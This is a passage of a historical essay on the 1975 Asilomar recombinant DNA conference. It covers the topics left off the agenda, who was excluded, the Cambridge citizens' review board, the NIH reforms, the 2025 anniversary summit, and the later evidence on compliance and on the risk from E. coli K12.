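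Janet Mertz already knew this debate when she came to Berg's laboratory. Yi describes a course she had taken at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation and asked who would decide how, and on whom, people used it. Mertz justified the SV40 project to herself partly by reasoning that putting DNA into *E. coli* was "still a long way from being able to change people's genes". She dropped the plan after Pollack objected, but his argument about infection was only part of her reason. In 1972 she was still joining SV40 DNA to plasmids in the test tube, but she destroyed the molecules instead of putting them into bacteria, and she later gave up recombinant DNA work altogether. She thought society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit.

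The agenda narrowed nearly every time one group passed the subject to another. At the Gordon Conference in 1973, younger scientists raised broad social questions, but Singer and Söll's letter to the academy was about hazards to laboratory workers and the public. The panel Berg assembled in reply considered whether experiments with hybrid DNA posed a serious problem. While preparing for the 1975 conference, Donald Brown, who ran the working group on the DNA of higher organisms, asked Signer about the risks of organisms that combined bacterial and animal DNA. Signer answered that he would like to discuss eugenics and who controls the direction of research, and he was not invited.

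Members of the public could still see the connection. Brandt found a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent Berg in February 1975. Quade had read the warnings of Watson, Kass and others, and asked the conference to confirm or deny that laboratories might produce human life entirely by artificial means by 1980. Berg wrote back by hand: "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference later this month."

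Berg had taken an interest in the wider questions. He had corresponded with Kass about them, and in January 1973 he brought Richard Roblin, who had written about gene therapy, to a smaller meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. But by 1975 the organisers had decided to keep these questions separate from the discussion of biohazards. Yi, drawing on the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy, reports that Baltimore wanted to exclude human genetic engineering because its ethical and political complications could obscure the technical discussion.

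### Patents and companies

There was no comparable announcement about commerce, although commercial use was not a remote prospect. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that researchers already hoped to make insulin in engineered bacteria, and that companies had sent representatives, including scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle.

The patent began with a *New York Times* article in May 1974. The article reported that Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, a student of Berg's, had copied frog genes in bacteria, and it described the "bacterial factories" that might follow. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read it and approached several scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the money from basic research to private industry. Cohen filed an invention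 disclosure with the university on 24 June 1974. A month later *Science* published the Berg letter, which Cohen and Boyer had signed. Stanford applied for the patent in November.

Berg learned of the patent application before the conference. Morrow, baffled that Stanford had not named him as an inventor, wrote to Berg on 23 January 1975 and asked how anyone could patent work that NIH had mainly paid for. By 10 February Reimers was reporting to a Stanford administrator on discussions with the university's biochemists, who worried about how it would look to file for a patent while telling everybody else to "go slow". A discussion in Berg's office covered dropping the application or handing it to an outside body. According to Cobb, the news had horrified Berg, but he also feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety.

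At the conference, Robert Helling, another of Cohen's co-authors, asked him about the patent application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. On 31 March, less than five weeks after the meeting ended, the patent office issued an initial decision approving most of the claims on the process.

Cohen had told Stanford's patent lawyer that he would not gain personally, and nothing in Yi's account suggests that the patent application influenced any of the containment grades. Even so, this omission is the hardest to defend. A debate about who should own gene cloning might have used up all four days, but telling the participants that an application existed would have taken about a minute. They were judging each other's assurances about risk and were entitled to know who had a financial interest. Cobb thinks disclosure would have made the attempt at self-governance look like a way of getting rich quick.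 He may well be right, but that is also a reason people would have wanted to know.

### What the critics say the omissions led to

Critics of the conference have made a broadly similar argument since the 1970s, though they tend to stress different parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Choosing which harms count is a value judgement, and scientific training gives nobody special authority to make it.
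2. When scientists present the chosen harms as a technical matter, they become the only people qualified to judge them.
3. Their short list then becomes official policy.
4. The questions they left out come back later, still unresolved.

*Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), an article opposing the biotechnology industry's influence on research, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the conference focused on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends". The biologist Sinsheimer had raised a related objection when he told NIH that its draft paid too little attention to what new combinations of genes might do.

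The record supports the critics of the agenda. Baltimore told the final session that people disagreed about whether the question of weapons was philosophical, and he treated that disagreement as grounds for leaving it out. He did not claim that weapons were unimportant or that the evidence was poor. The technical discussion also involved value judgements. At the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Virology could not settle whether he was right. But a panel of senators or clergymen would also have had to choose what to discuss. The criticism is strongest where the people choosing had an interest in the outcome, and Baltimore at least knew that they did. In 1974 he told an audience at MIT that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", and that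 scientists were caught between their self-interest and the public interest.

*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), argues that scientists narrow the questions to the risks they know best, so everyone else has to defer to them. It adds that experts then dismiss dissent as ignorance, when the public often understands the science well enough but wants something else from it.

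Berg's reply to Quade fits this description, as does Krimsky's account of Baltimore's reason for setting ethics aside. The exclusion was only partial, since the organisers invited lawyers, whose role the National Library of Medicine describes as helping to consider legal and ethical issues. But it was the prospect of being sued that impressed the participants. More awkwardly for the organisers, they had admitted that molecular biologists were not the leading experts even on the narrow technical question. They deferred questions about values because those were not technical, yet settled a technical question that was partly outside their field.

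Wright takes a harsher view than the others of how the list became policy. Wain-Hobson quotes an email from her in *Spineless. Again*, an essay for a group Wright belongs to that campaigns against risky virus research. In the email, she calls the conference "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She says the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications because those were the most fundamental questions and would have upset the arrangement.

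The sequence of events partly supports this. NIH had its advisory committee before the conference and took up the Asilomar recommendations immediately afterwards. But if NIH had already settled on this course, the conference alone did not turn a narrow list into policy. As a funder of health research, NIH was always likely to want rules about laboratories, and it had no power over Soviet weapons. NIH also went further than the conference in at least one respect. Its 1976 guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of altered organisms, which Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha complain the scientists at Asilomar never considered. That prohibition did not prevent the later fight over genetically modified crops, in which, they argue, the public reopened everything the conference had closed, including patents, food security and the effects on farmers.

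Hurlbut returned to the argument ten years later in *Taking responsibility* (2025), accepting that self-governance may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but arguing that it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". This is the least certain part of the critics' case. The excluded questions did come back, but they might have come back anyway. People fought over modified crops when companies began to sell them, and over edited embryos when editing became possible. Nobody knows how those fights would have gone after a broader conference, so critics cannot show that the 1975 agenda made them worse.

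### The organisers' case for a short agenda

Berg (2004) answers the critics in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. In 1974 scientists had stopped certain experiments because of a possible danger to health. Other people were waiting to do them, so somebody had to decide whether the work could resume. The meeting was short, so it had to concentrate on assessing and reducing the risks. Germ-line therapy (changing genes that people pass on to their children), genetic screening and modified food were "still far in the future", and the organisers accepted that others would deal with such matters when they became imminent and could be estimated.

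Berg also thinks that a broader meeting would have failed. Scientists who disagreed about the danger of mouse DNA could still compromise, because nearly all of them wanted the work to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves. He sees no such common interest in disputes over embryos or inherited changes, which involve religious belief and deeply held values. He writes that a conference on those would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". Compromise might be possible only through politics, where the majority prevails.

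The events of February 1975 lend some support to keeping the agenda narrow. The participants barely agreed on laboratory rules, ran out of time before they got to monitoring, and were divided over a single paragraph on weapons. Adding cloning and eugenics to Thursday morning's discussion would not have helped them reach agreement.

The 2025 anniversary meeting was something like a test of a broader agenda. Its organisers invited people from six continents, including social scientists, activists and artists, and gave them five broad themes. Cobb, who took part, reports that participants soon realised they could not adopt even one position document for each theme. They produced nearly 30 separate statements, which they called "entreaties", and published the 27 that at least a tenth of them endorsed. The biologist Richard Roberts, who had also attended in 1975, was disappointed by the lack of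 a really clear agenda. Cobb is less concerned and regards the entreaties as beginnings. The comparison is rough, since the 2025 participants had no pause to lift and therefore no deadline for a decision, but it does suggest that a broad agenda has the drawback Berg describes.

His argument about timing is weaker, and it works much better for some subjects than for others. He was right about altering human beings. No one could do it in 1975 or for a long time afterwards, and people who discussed it then would have been guessing at the methods and the risks. Weapons were a near prospect, though FERMENT was secret and the organisers are unlikely to have known about it. Commerce was also close, since Stanford had filed its patent application three months earlier and Berg had known about it for weeks.

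The plasmid group had not asked for a debate on military ethics, only for a few sentences in the final statement to pass the matter on to governments. The organisers could have kept their short agenda and still published a list of what they had left out and who ought to take it up. That would have caused them little difficulty, except perhaps with the participants who thought that any such sentence infringed free inquiry.

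### Where the questions went

If other people were going to deal with the remaining issues, as Berg assumed, then it matters whether they did.

Of the questions kept off the agenda, weapons had the most obvious forum elsewhere. After the telephone call, Baltimore and Robert Mikulak of the arms control agency discussed getting an official interpretation that the convention outlawed the use of recombinant DNA to develop weapons. That position won support at a UN disarmament conference in 1976, and the convention's first review conference adopted it in 1980. Within about five years, governments had given the plasmid group much of what it wanted on paper. But Cobb calls the convention "largely toothless", and the Soviet programme continued.

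No other forum existed for questions about commercial interests. A patent office decides whether an invention is new and who invented it, so it has no reason to ask whether the applicant should be helping to write safety rules. The issue emerged piecemeal after the conference. In 1976 Roy Curtiss, who built the weakened bacterium chi-1776, warned NIH that people might see researchers as having a vested interest in the guidelines. That June, someone at an MIT symposium asked whether anyone was patenting DNA cloning. Baltimore, who was chairing, invited Cohen to comment, and Cohen said Stanford would make its industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. NIH had no authority over companies that paid for their own work, so licensing offered a way to reach them, and participants in 1975 might have wanted to discuss it. One participant later complained that the conference "did little or nothing"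 about the effect of business-driven biotechnology on universities and society.

Several forums considered the alteration of human beings. A US presidential commission published a report on it, *Splicing Life*, in 1982. The commission's executive director was Capron, the law professor who had been at Asilomar. The RAC later reviewed proposals for gene therapy. Some of what followed was the kind of politics Berg had in mind. In 1994 an NIH panel concluded that it could be ethical to create human embryos for certain research, and within hours President Clinton announced that he disagreed.

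Then CRISPR made it much cheaper and easier to edit genes at a chosen place, including genes in embryos. Jennifer Doudna, one of its developers, called a meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015, and according to the Center for Genetics and Society she modeled it on the 1975 conference. Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, notes that the biologists and ethicists who attended described themselves as "interested stakeholders". That spring they, including Berg and Baltimore, called for a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that would pass to future generations. Forty years earlier, Baltimore had told biologists to leave human genetics out of the discussion. He now argued for an international meeting on the subject in *Why We Need a Summit on Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and drew a warning from *Brave New World*.

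Containment did not suit the question of human germ-line editing very well. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes the success of the 1970s pause to a two-step containment strategy, and asks whether a ban on editing the human germ line can deliver the trust it promises. In 1975, scientists could offer the public sealed rooms and bacteria that died outdoors. They could offer no similar safeguard for an edited child, who is supposed to leave the clinic and may later have children.

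In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose genes he had edited. Scientists and bioethicists around the world condemned him. They had been discussing the matter in public for nearly four years, and there had already been an international summit and a call for a moratorium, so a lack of discussion cannot explain what he did. A series of summits, the most recent in 2023, has opposed changing the human germ line, and Cobb notes that most countries prohibit it. The 2025 anniversary meeting did not debate human genetic engineering.

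## Who was absent, and what changed when outsiders took part?

The people who kept the 1975 agenda short also controlled the guest list, and Berg made the final decisions about it. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning* that the invited scientists were all among the elite of molecular biology and that nobody came to represent an organisation. Therefore, no union represented laboratory technicians, and no council or environmental group represented the towns around the laboratories, even though technicians and neighbours were among the people an escaped bacterium was most likely to reach.

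### The people in the room

Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a history of how scholars recorded the dispute, finds that molecular biologists were the largest group, followed by geneticists, biochemists, virologists and embryologists. He also counts three lawyers and a medical ethicist. According to Cobb, few participants were women, virtually all were white, and nobody came from China or the Global South. Brenner recalled a year later that "pretty old people" had done the real discussing and that the graduate students had been very quiet.

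Some relevant experts were scarce too. Ephraim Anderson of Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection. After the working group on plasmids presented its long list of precautions, he asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little experience.

The absence of Matthew Meselson of Harvard was more surprising. He was an expert on bacterial genetics and biological warfare, and he had helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to abandon American biological weapons. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's papers or Berg's that anyone had considered inviting him. If Meselson had been in the audience, Baltimore might have found it harder to exclude weapons from the discussion on the first morning.

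A more representative meeting might not have been more cautious. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, had agreed to join the organising committee but took no part in its work and missed the conference. He told Berg he had been ill. A colleague remembered a more complicated excuse, part of which was that Jerne "thought the whole damn thing was wrong", because he believed scientists should be free to follow their curiosity without guidelines. His absence may have made it easier for the others to agree.

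One participant, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, persistently argued for more caution. He studied hybrids of two animal viruses and wanted other laboratories to accept precautions before he sent them samples. In 1971 Watson, whom Lewis had never met, walked up to him and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. At Asilomar the working group on animal viruses proposed to let most experiments go ahead under existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Lewis refused to sign and wrote a minority report alone, asking researchers to wait for safer carriers. A day later the group unanimously issued a new version that endorsed biological as well as physical containment. Lewis was not solely responsible for the change, since Brenner had meanwhile been persuading people to support the use of weakened bacteria, but it is a small example of how much one person with a different view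 of the risk might matter.

### Reporters and lawyers

The organisers invited sixteen journalists, on condition that they file nothing until the conference was over. When participants noticed the reporters' microphones, they decided that the press could record the sessions for help in writing their stories but could not broadcast the tapes. The conference was more open than Berg's smaller Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, to which nobody had tried to invite the press.

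Berg later argued that the journalists' presence had increased public trust. Journalists made up about a tenth of attendees and were free to describe and criticise whatever they heard. On this view, the conference was never really closed, because the public took part through newspapers. The argument has some merit, since much of what critics now hold against the meeting, including Watson's outbursts and the quarrels of the last morning, is known because reporters wrote it down or the tapes survive.

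But the embargo meant that nobody outside could respond until the scientists had voted. Readers learned what had been decided, and some learned a great deal about how, but the publicity came too late for them to ask for another hazard to be added or for a stricter grade. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a blog post about how scientists present their own responsibility, describes the public at both meetings as mainly an audience.

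The lawyers at the conference made much the same point. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, had arranged the Wednesday evening panel that frightened the scientists with talk of liability. He told them that the public was paying for their research and would have to have its say. Capron said that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on being involved. He compared the conference's long technical sessions to "counter-phobic behavior", meaning the participants were dealing with their fear by immersing themselves in the thing they feared.

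The scientists seem to have taken this argument for letting the public in mainly as a reason to finish before the public got involved. Capron recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers warned that if the researchers did not take the lead, others who were less well informed and less sympathetic to the field would step in. Fredrickson writes that the audience grew more determined to close ranks as the evening went on.

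### The letter nobody discussed

On the same Wednesday, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists that campaigned against military and corporate control of research. Its signers were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, including Beckwith. They did not believe that molecular biologists could wisely regulate this technology alone, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for public participation had taken effect.

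Nobody from Science for the People attended, for reasons that Cobb calls complex. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and a member of the group, said it would have been "a set-up, to have one left guy" among a hundred and fifty people. The conference never formally discussed the group's letter. Brenner, who regretted the group's absence, said that most people "just read and threw away" the letter.

King's refusal is understandable, because he had reason to expect that a single critic would lend the meeting legitimacy without affecting its result. But it also had a drawback, since Lewis, who was outnumbered too, at least got his objection into a working group's report. Lewis, however, was arguing about how much containment a virus needed, while Science for the People was arguing about who should decide, and the organisers had a procedure only for the first kind of disagreement.

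That objection reached the Senate in May 1975, when Edward Kennedy, who chaired its health subcommittee, commended the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that they had been making public policy in private. "In private" was not quite fair, since sixteen reporters attended the meeting. The rest of his complaint is harder to answer, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, even though the decision depended on how much risk other people should bear.

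Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, made a similar argument about the rest of the world in a 2025 editorial in *Science*. According to her school's summary, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025), she thinks the conference reinforced the ideas that only people with the relevant scientific expertise should guide the rules and that physical risks should come first. When genetically modified crops arrived, many countries in the Global South saw the problem differently. Civil society groups and think tanks consulted farmers, some governments contested the patents, and some banned or suspended certain biotechnologies. Western scientists dismissed these responses, and Parthasarathy thinks they missed a chance to see how the technology was connected with politics, economics and culture.

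The summary wrongly limits the participants to the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union sent a delegation, and Cobb notes that more than twenty members of the European Molecular Biology Organization attended. This doesn't affect her main point, but inviting people from more countries would not have been enough to meet it. If Berg had applied the same test to India or Brazil, he would have invited molecular biologists, who would probably have talked about *E. coli*. To get seeds and patents discussed, he would have had to invite farmers or economists and give them something to decide.

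### Cambridge puts the question to its residents

The first real trial of outside participation took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the spring of 1976 Harvard planned to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory, with $500,000 from NIH. The molecular biologist Mark Ptashne had proposed the laboratory, but some of his colleagues objected, above all Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the plan in the *Boston Phoenix* and, after talking with Hubbard and Wald, called for a public hearing.

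Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard before, over its tax privileges, and he enjoyed having an audience. He later admitted that he had "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" because the press was never satisfied without it. The first hearing was on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, and reportedly lasted until midnight. Vellucci told the scientists to avoid "the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. He asked whether they could guarantee that there was no risk, whether scientists ever had accidents, and whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

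That last question was a good one, because the containment codes did not require more for a laboratory in a crowded city than for one in a desert. David Clem, a city councillor, also asked how Ptashne could already know enough about the genes of higher organisms to rule out a danger, when he wanted the laboratory in order to find out how those genes worked. Ptashne answered such worries by saying that the risk was purely hypothetical and that most molecular biologists agreed with him.

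King, who had stayed away from Asilomar, testified here. He attacked NIH's role in both funding the research and writing its rules, which he said was "like having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety". Clem's and Vellucci's questions were about particular experiments, but King objected to NIH holding both roles, so no change to the grades could have resolved his objection.

After a second hearing on 7 July, the council asked the universities to suspend work at P3 and P4. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published soon afterwards, describes a three-month "good faith" moratorium that passed five to four. Leber gives six months, probably because the council later extended the moratorium. The council also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

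The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board's members, and he explained how he did it in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). Some people had advised him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would fight over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists because the subject was so complex. He rejected that too. The council was involved because scientists disagreed, so he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists with a stake in the experiments control them.

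He appointed nine residents, none of whom did research in the field. They included:

- a structural engineer, and a businessman who had once been mayor;
- a nurse who was also a social worker, and a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board;
- a physician certified in infectious diseases, and the city's health commissioner;
- Sheldon Krimsky, the future historian of the controversy.

Berg had wanted people who knew the experiments, but his participants had a stake in the answer. Sullivan wanted people who would have to live near the experiments and could be persuaded either way, although they had to learn basic concepts such as what a plasmid was.

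The board met for about five months and cross-examined experts from both sides. It could hire consultants, ask for reports from the universities' biohazard committees and inspect laboratory plans. In January 1977 it recommended allowing Harvard to go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further conditions. In February the council turned the recommendations into an ordinance, which Leber calls the first legislation on recombinant DNA research in the United States.

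The Cambridge rules differed from NIH's more in who oversaw the laboratories than in what they prohibited. Cambridge created its own biohazards committee to check that researchers followed the guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, it also required the committees overseeing the research to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and required workers to have specific safety training. In at least one city, then, technicians, who had been absent in 1975, were represented in oversight. The board also dealt with how to check that laboratories complied, a subject the scientists at Asilomar had not reached by lunch on Thursday.

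Citizen participation did not change the definition of the hazard very much. In his letter, Sullivan had asked whether P3 research might harm public health within the city, and had told the board to study containment, monitoring and accidents such as fires. Vellucci had asked whether the scientists were wise enough to choose "which direction the future of mankind should take". The board had no instructions to answer that question, or to consider weapons, patents or the alteration of human beings. Given a narrow question similar to the one at Asilomar, the board's nine citizens reached a conclusion close to that of the hundred and fifty scientists there.

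The evidence from Cambridge fits two explanations. The scientists' grades may have been reasonable, so that sensible outsiders who studied them came to accept them. Or the result may have depended more on who wrote the question than on who answered it.

The effect on trust was clearer, at least among the people closest to the dispute. Wald opposed the research and Meselson supported it, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. Although Wald had more or less lost, he said that its members had educated themselves successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Science for the People probably would not have said the same of the 1975 conference.

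Krimsky, who was on the board, and other historians who sympathised with it presented Cambridge as the democratic opposite of Asilomar, which Leber calls partly a myth. The city already had a habit of appointing citizens' committees. Harvard had nearly approved the laboratory before the hearings, and both universities ran a publicity campaign that included letters to Vellucci from Watson and Berg. Much of the argument was still between scientists, though now in public. These corrections are fair, but they mostly concern how new and powerful the board was. They do not show that its extra safeguards were worthless or that Wald was wrong to respect it.

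Harvard never used the laboratory for P3 experiments. By the time it was ready, NIH had relaxed the guidelines and Ptashne could do his work in an ordinary laboratory. In 1983, when the company Biogen opened in Cambridge, Vellucci said in a speech that he had no worries about recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes.

### Congress, and a wider committee at NIH

Other places followed Cambridge, including Berkeley, San Diego and Princeton. Universities would have found one national law easier to follow than a different ordinance in each town, and Kennedy helped to bring the subject before Congress. His own bill would have put a separate national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, in charge of regulation. This would have directly addressed King's objection about the tobacco industry.

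Between 1976 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA and passed none. Biologists lobbied hard against the stricter ones, and their case became easier to make as new evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was less dangerous than people had feared. NIH therefore kept control of the rules, so any wider participation at the national level would have to happen inside the agency.

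By then NIH was conducting more of its business in public. On 15 December 1977 Fredrickson convened a meeting to consider relaxing the guidelines. Unlike Asilomar, it was open to people without an invitation, and Carlson and Goldhaber (1977), in *Recombinant DNA*, reported an overflow crowd. A year later Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, changed the RAC section of the revised guidelines to enlarge the committee and include more people who knew about law, ethics, public attitudes, the environment, or public and occupational health. Universities had to include some people with no other connection to the institution on their biohazard committees.

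The committee's work also changed. In 1976 it had mainly been a group of specialists who drafted technical rules. From the end of 1978, NIH had to publish proposals for important changes to the guidelines and for exceptions to the prohibitions, give the public time to comment, and then seek the committee's advice. Outsiders now sat on the committee and could see the draft before the vote, neither of which had been true at Asilomar.

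The new members mostly presided over deregulation, though. The revision that widened the committee also contained the first substantial relaxation of the rules since Asilomar, and the committee went on relaxing them for years. This would have surprised anyone who expected lay members to be more fearful than scientists. One explanation is that the evidence had changed and the new members could follow it. A more suspicious one is that the change in membership made the relaxation easier to defend. Both are probably partly true, and neither suggests that the new members changed the list of laboratory hazards.

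The subject matter did eventually widen. According to Fredrickson, a principal item at the RAC's forty-second meeting, in February 1990, was a proposal to extend an experiment that put a recombinant gene into cancer patients as a marker. Baltimore had kept human genetics off the agenda in 1975, but fifteen years later, rules derived from the conference's own required a public committee to discuss it. The new members may have helped the committee deal with such questions. But the committee took up human experiments once researchers wanted to do them, so the advance of the technique is enough to explain the wider agenda.

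The reform did not resolve King's complaint. The RAC still advised the agency that funded the research, and private companies were still free to ignore its rules.

### The 2025 summit

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", tried to correct the omissions in the 1975 guest list. Participants came from 25 countries, and around a fifth were younger researchers, who had their own group and opening statement. The others included policymakers, members of Indigenous populations, campaigners for and against modified crops, and a ballet company. One of the summit's five themes was biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded from discussion in 1975.

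Wider participation in 2025 changed which harms people discussed. The main hazard in 1975 was an organism that escaped, whereas one working group in 2025 discussed organisms released on purpose, such as the engineered bacteria that American farmers already use to fix nitrogen on millions of acres. Other participants wanted to discuss who owns genetic resources, who profits from them, and whether Indigenous communities control the data. None of these issues would have fitted into the four grades of the 1975 statement.

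Turning this longer list into decisions was the difficult part. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that participants spent three months after the summit drafting, revising and endorsing the 27 entreaties. Under the 10 per cent rule, an entreaty could be published with the endorsement of only one participant in ten. The rule protected minority views, which Science for the People would have appreciated in 1975, but it also means readers cannot tell from publication alone what the participants as a whole believed.

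Participants came closest to agreement on mirror life. The molecules of living things have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove, and mirror life would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness. A mirror bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Dozens of leading researchers had published a warning about it before the summit. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota synthetic biologist who attended, belonged to a group that had called for a moratorium. The entreaties reject the idea that mirror life is inevitable. But the wider guest list contributed little to this agreement, because specialists had reached most of it beforehand, much as Berg's small committee had in 1974.

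Participants disagreed more about artificial intelligence. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, reports that some regarded AI in biology as hype, some used it but worried that others would misuse their open tools, some saw no new risk, and a small group opposed any regulation. The organisers had planned four working groups on the subject, but only two took place. The resulting entreaty is still among the most detailed. It proposes ways to detect dangerous molecules designed with AI tools, confidential logs of orders for synthetic DNA, and tiered access modelled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 conference.

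An example from the discussions shows the problem with such tiers. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out the sequences of viruses that infect people. Within a month of publication, a user had put the data back and released the altered model online. A rule in 1975 could work if a few dozen laboratories followed it, but a safeguard on a freely available model can be undone by one person who was not invited to the discussions.

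Kosmehl, one of the younger invitees, was disappointed. She works for Save Our Seeds, which campaigns for strict control of genetic engineering, so she was likely to be critical. She complains that most participants still worked in biotechnology, and that many of those born abroad had trained and made their careers in the United States. People from the Global South attended but did not organise the working groups. She describes sessions that turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers, and a scientist who told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". On the last day, some participants wanted to rename a proposed set of environmental safety levels because the word "safety" left out the benefits of releasing organisms.

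Cobb, who also took part, writes much more warmly about the younger researchers and the range of people he met. But he too noticed that few if any speakers directly criticised the biotechnology industry's focus on profit. The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance. Participants in 2025 could raise almost any subject, but the people who knew the technology and made their living from it still did much of the talking.

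Cambridge's residents had a narrow question and a council that could stop Harvard, and they got a few extra safeguards that the universities had to obey. The participants in 2025 took on a very broad question, but nobody had to do anything they asked. Making Science Public contrasts the 1975 scientists' promise to accept restrictions with the 2025 entreaties, which ask other people to act. NIH could turn that promise into rules, but the entreaties give regulators no similar commitment to work from. The summit suggests that a longer list of hazards does little for the people it is meant to help unless some organization is ready to act on it.

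Even with an open agenda, some subjects got little or no discussion. The organisers had specifically drawn attention to gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become, but hardly anyone discussed it. They had also invited some critics of gene drives, which spread a modification through a wild population, but gene drives did not come up. Cobb's only explanation is that discussions sometimes have "their own logic".

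## Did the scientists' rules work?

When people call the 1975 conference a success, they may mean that laboratories observed the moratorium, that nobody was harmed, that the research continued, or that the public trusted the result. Laboratories seem to have observed the moratorium, and the research certainly continued, but the public took years to trust the result. There is no known case of harm, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the risk was always small.

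### Compliance

*The Asilomar Conference*, Grace's (2015) case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium even though many disliked it. Her main evidence is a statement by Berg. Nobody inspected laboratories between July 1974 and February 1975, so Berg could only report that he had not heard of a violation. His report is still some evidence of compliance, since he and the other signers knew nearly everyone in the field. The moratorium was also fairly easy to observe because it covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months.

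The NIH guidelines required much more, and for years. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End*, a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson in 1976, a member of Harvard's biology department predicted that nobody would or could enforce many of them. Every level of containment required insect and rodent control, but the speaker worked in a fifty-year-old building overrun with small red Egyptian ants that nobody could get rid of.

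The best-known breach came during the race to clone the insulin gene, when, Yi notes, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules. They had used a plasmid before NIH certified it, a breach of authorisation that did not involve an escape. Yi still takes the commercial races of the late 1970s as a sign that nobody was regulating the technique very effectively.

Grace is more confident, even about companies, which did not have to follow the guidelines. Baltimore told her that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the RAC, NIH's advisory committee. She thinks companies were stricter than most universities because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. In January 1980 NIH gave companies a formal way to comply voluntarily, by registering experiments and asking NIH to certify new hosts. But a company that did not volunteer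 did not have to tell NIH anything, and Baltimore was praising a system he had helped to create. Open defiance was probably rare, but nobody can say how often laboratories quietly skipped precautions.

### Research and public trust

The research did well. Talbot (1983) recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that thousands of laboratories were using the technique by 1983. Researchers had engineered bacteria to make insulin, human growth hormone and interferon. They had also learned that genes in complex organisms contain stretches of DNA that do not code for protein, a major finding that owed much to cloning.

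Experiments in the upper grades progressed more slowly because few laboratories had the required facilities. The rules therefore let the field as a whole flourish but slowed part of it, including research on tumour viruses.

The claim about trust is the most doubtful of the four. Berg told Grace that scientists gained a lot of public trust by raising the dangers themselves and accepting strict rules, and that they would not have had it if someone else had raised the issue. But Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, describes angry disputes in towns and in Congress after the conference, and attempts to have courts ban all such experiments. He thinks "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" passed before scientists and the public largely made up.

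Both men were giving their impressions, and both had been responsible for decisions that had angered people. Berg may be right that the anger would otherwise have been worse. But by the time it faded, NIH had opened its procedures to the public, Cambridge had held its own inquiry, and experts had become much less worried about the hazards. Any of these could have calmed people at least as much as the conference did.

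### Could K12 start an epidemic?

In 1975 the scientists were mostly guessing whether *E. coli* carrying foreign DNA could spread among people and whether the DNA would then harm them.

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could turn into an epidemic strain. According to Talbot, they reached a consensus that K12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it a pathogen. The biological case for this is quite persuasive. K12 does not normally settle in a healthy gut. To cause an epidemic it would have to survive there, multiply, make its host ill and reach another person. An experiment typically added one gene or less to the thousands the bacterium already had, and so small an addition would be unlikely to supply all those abilities.

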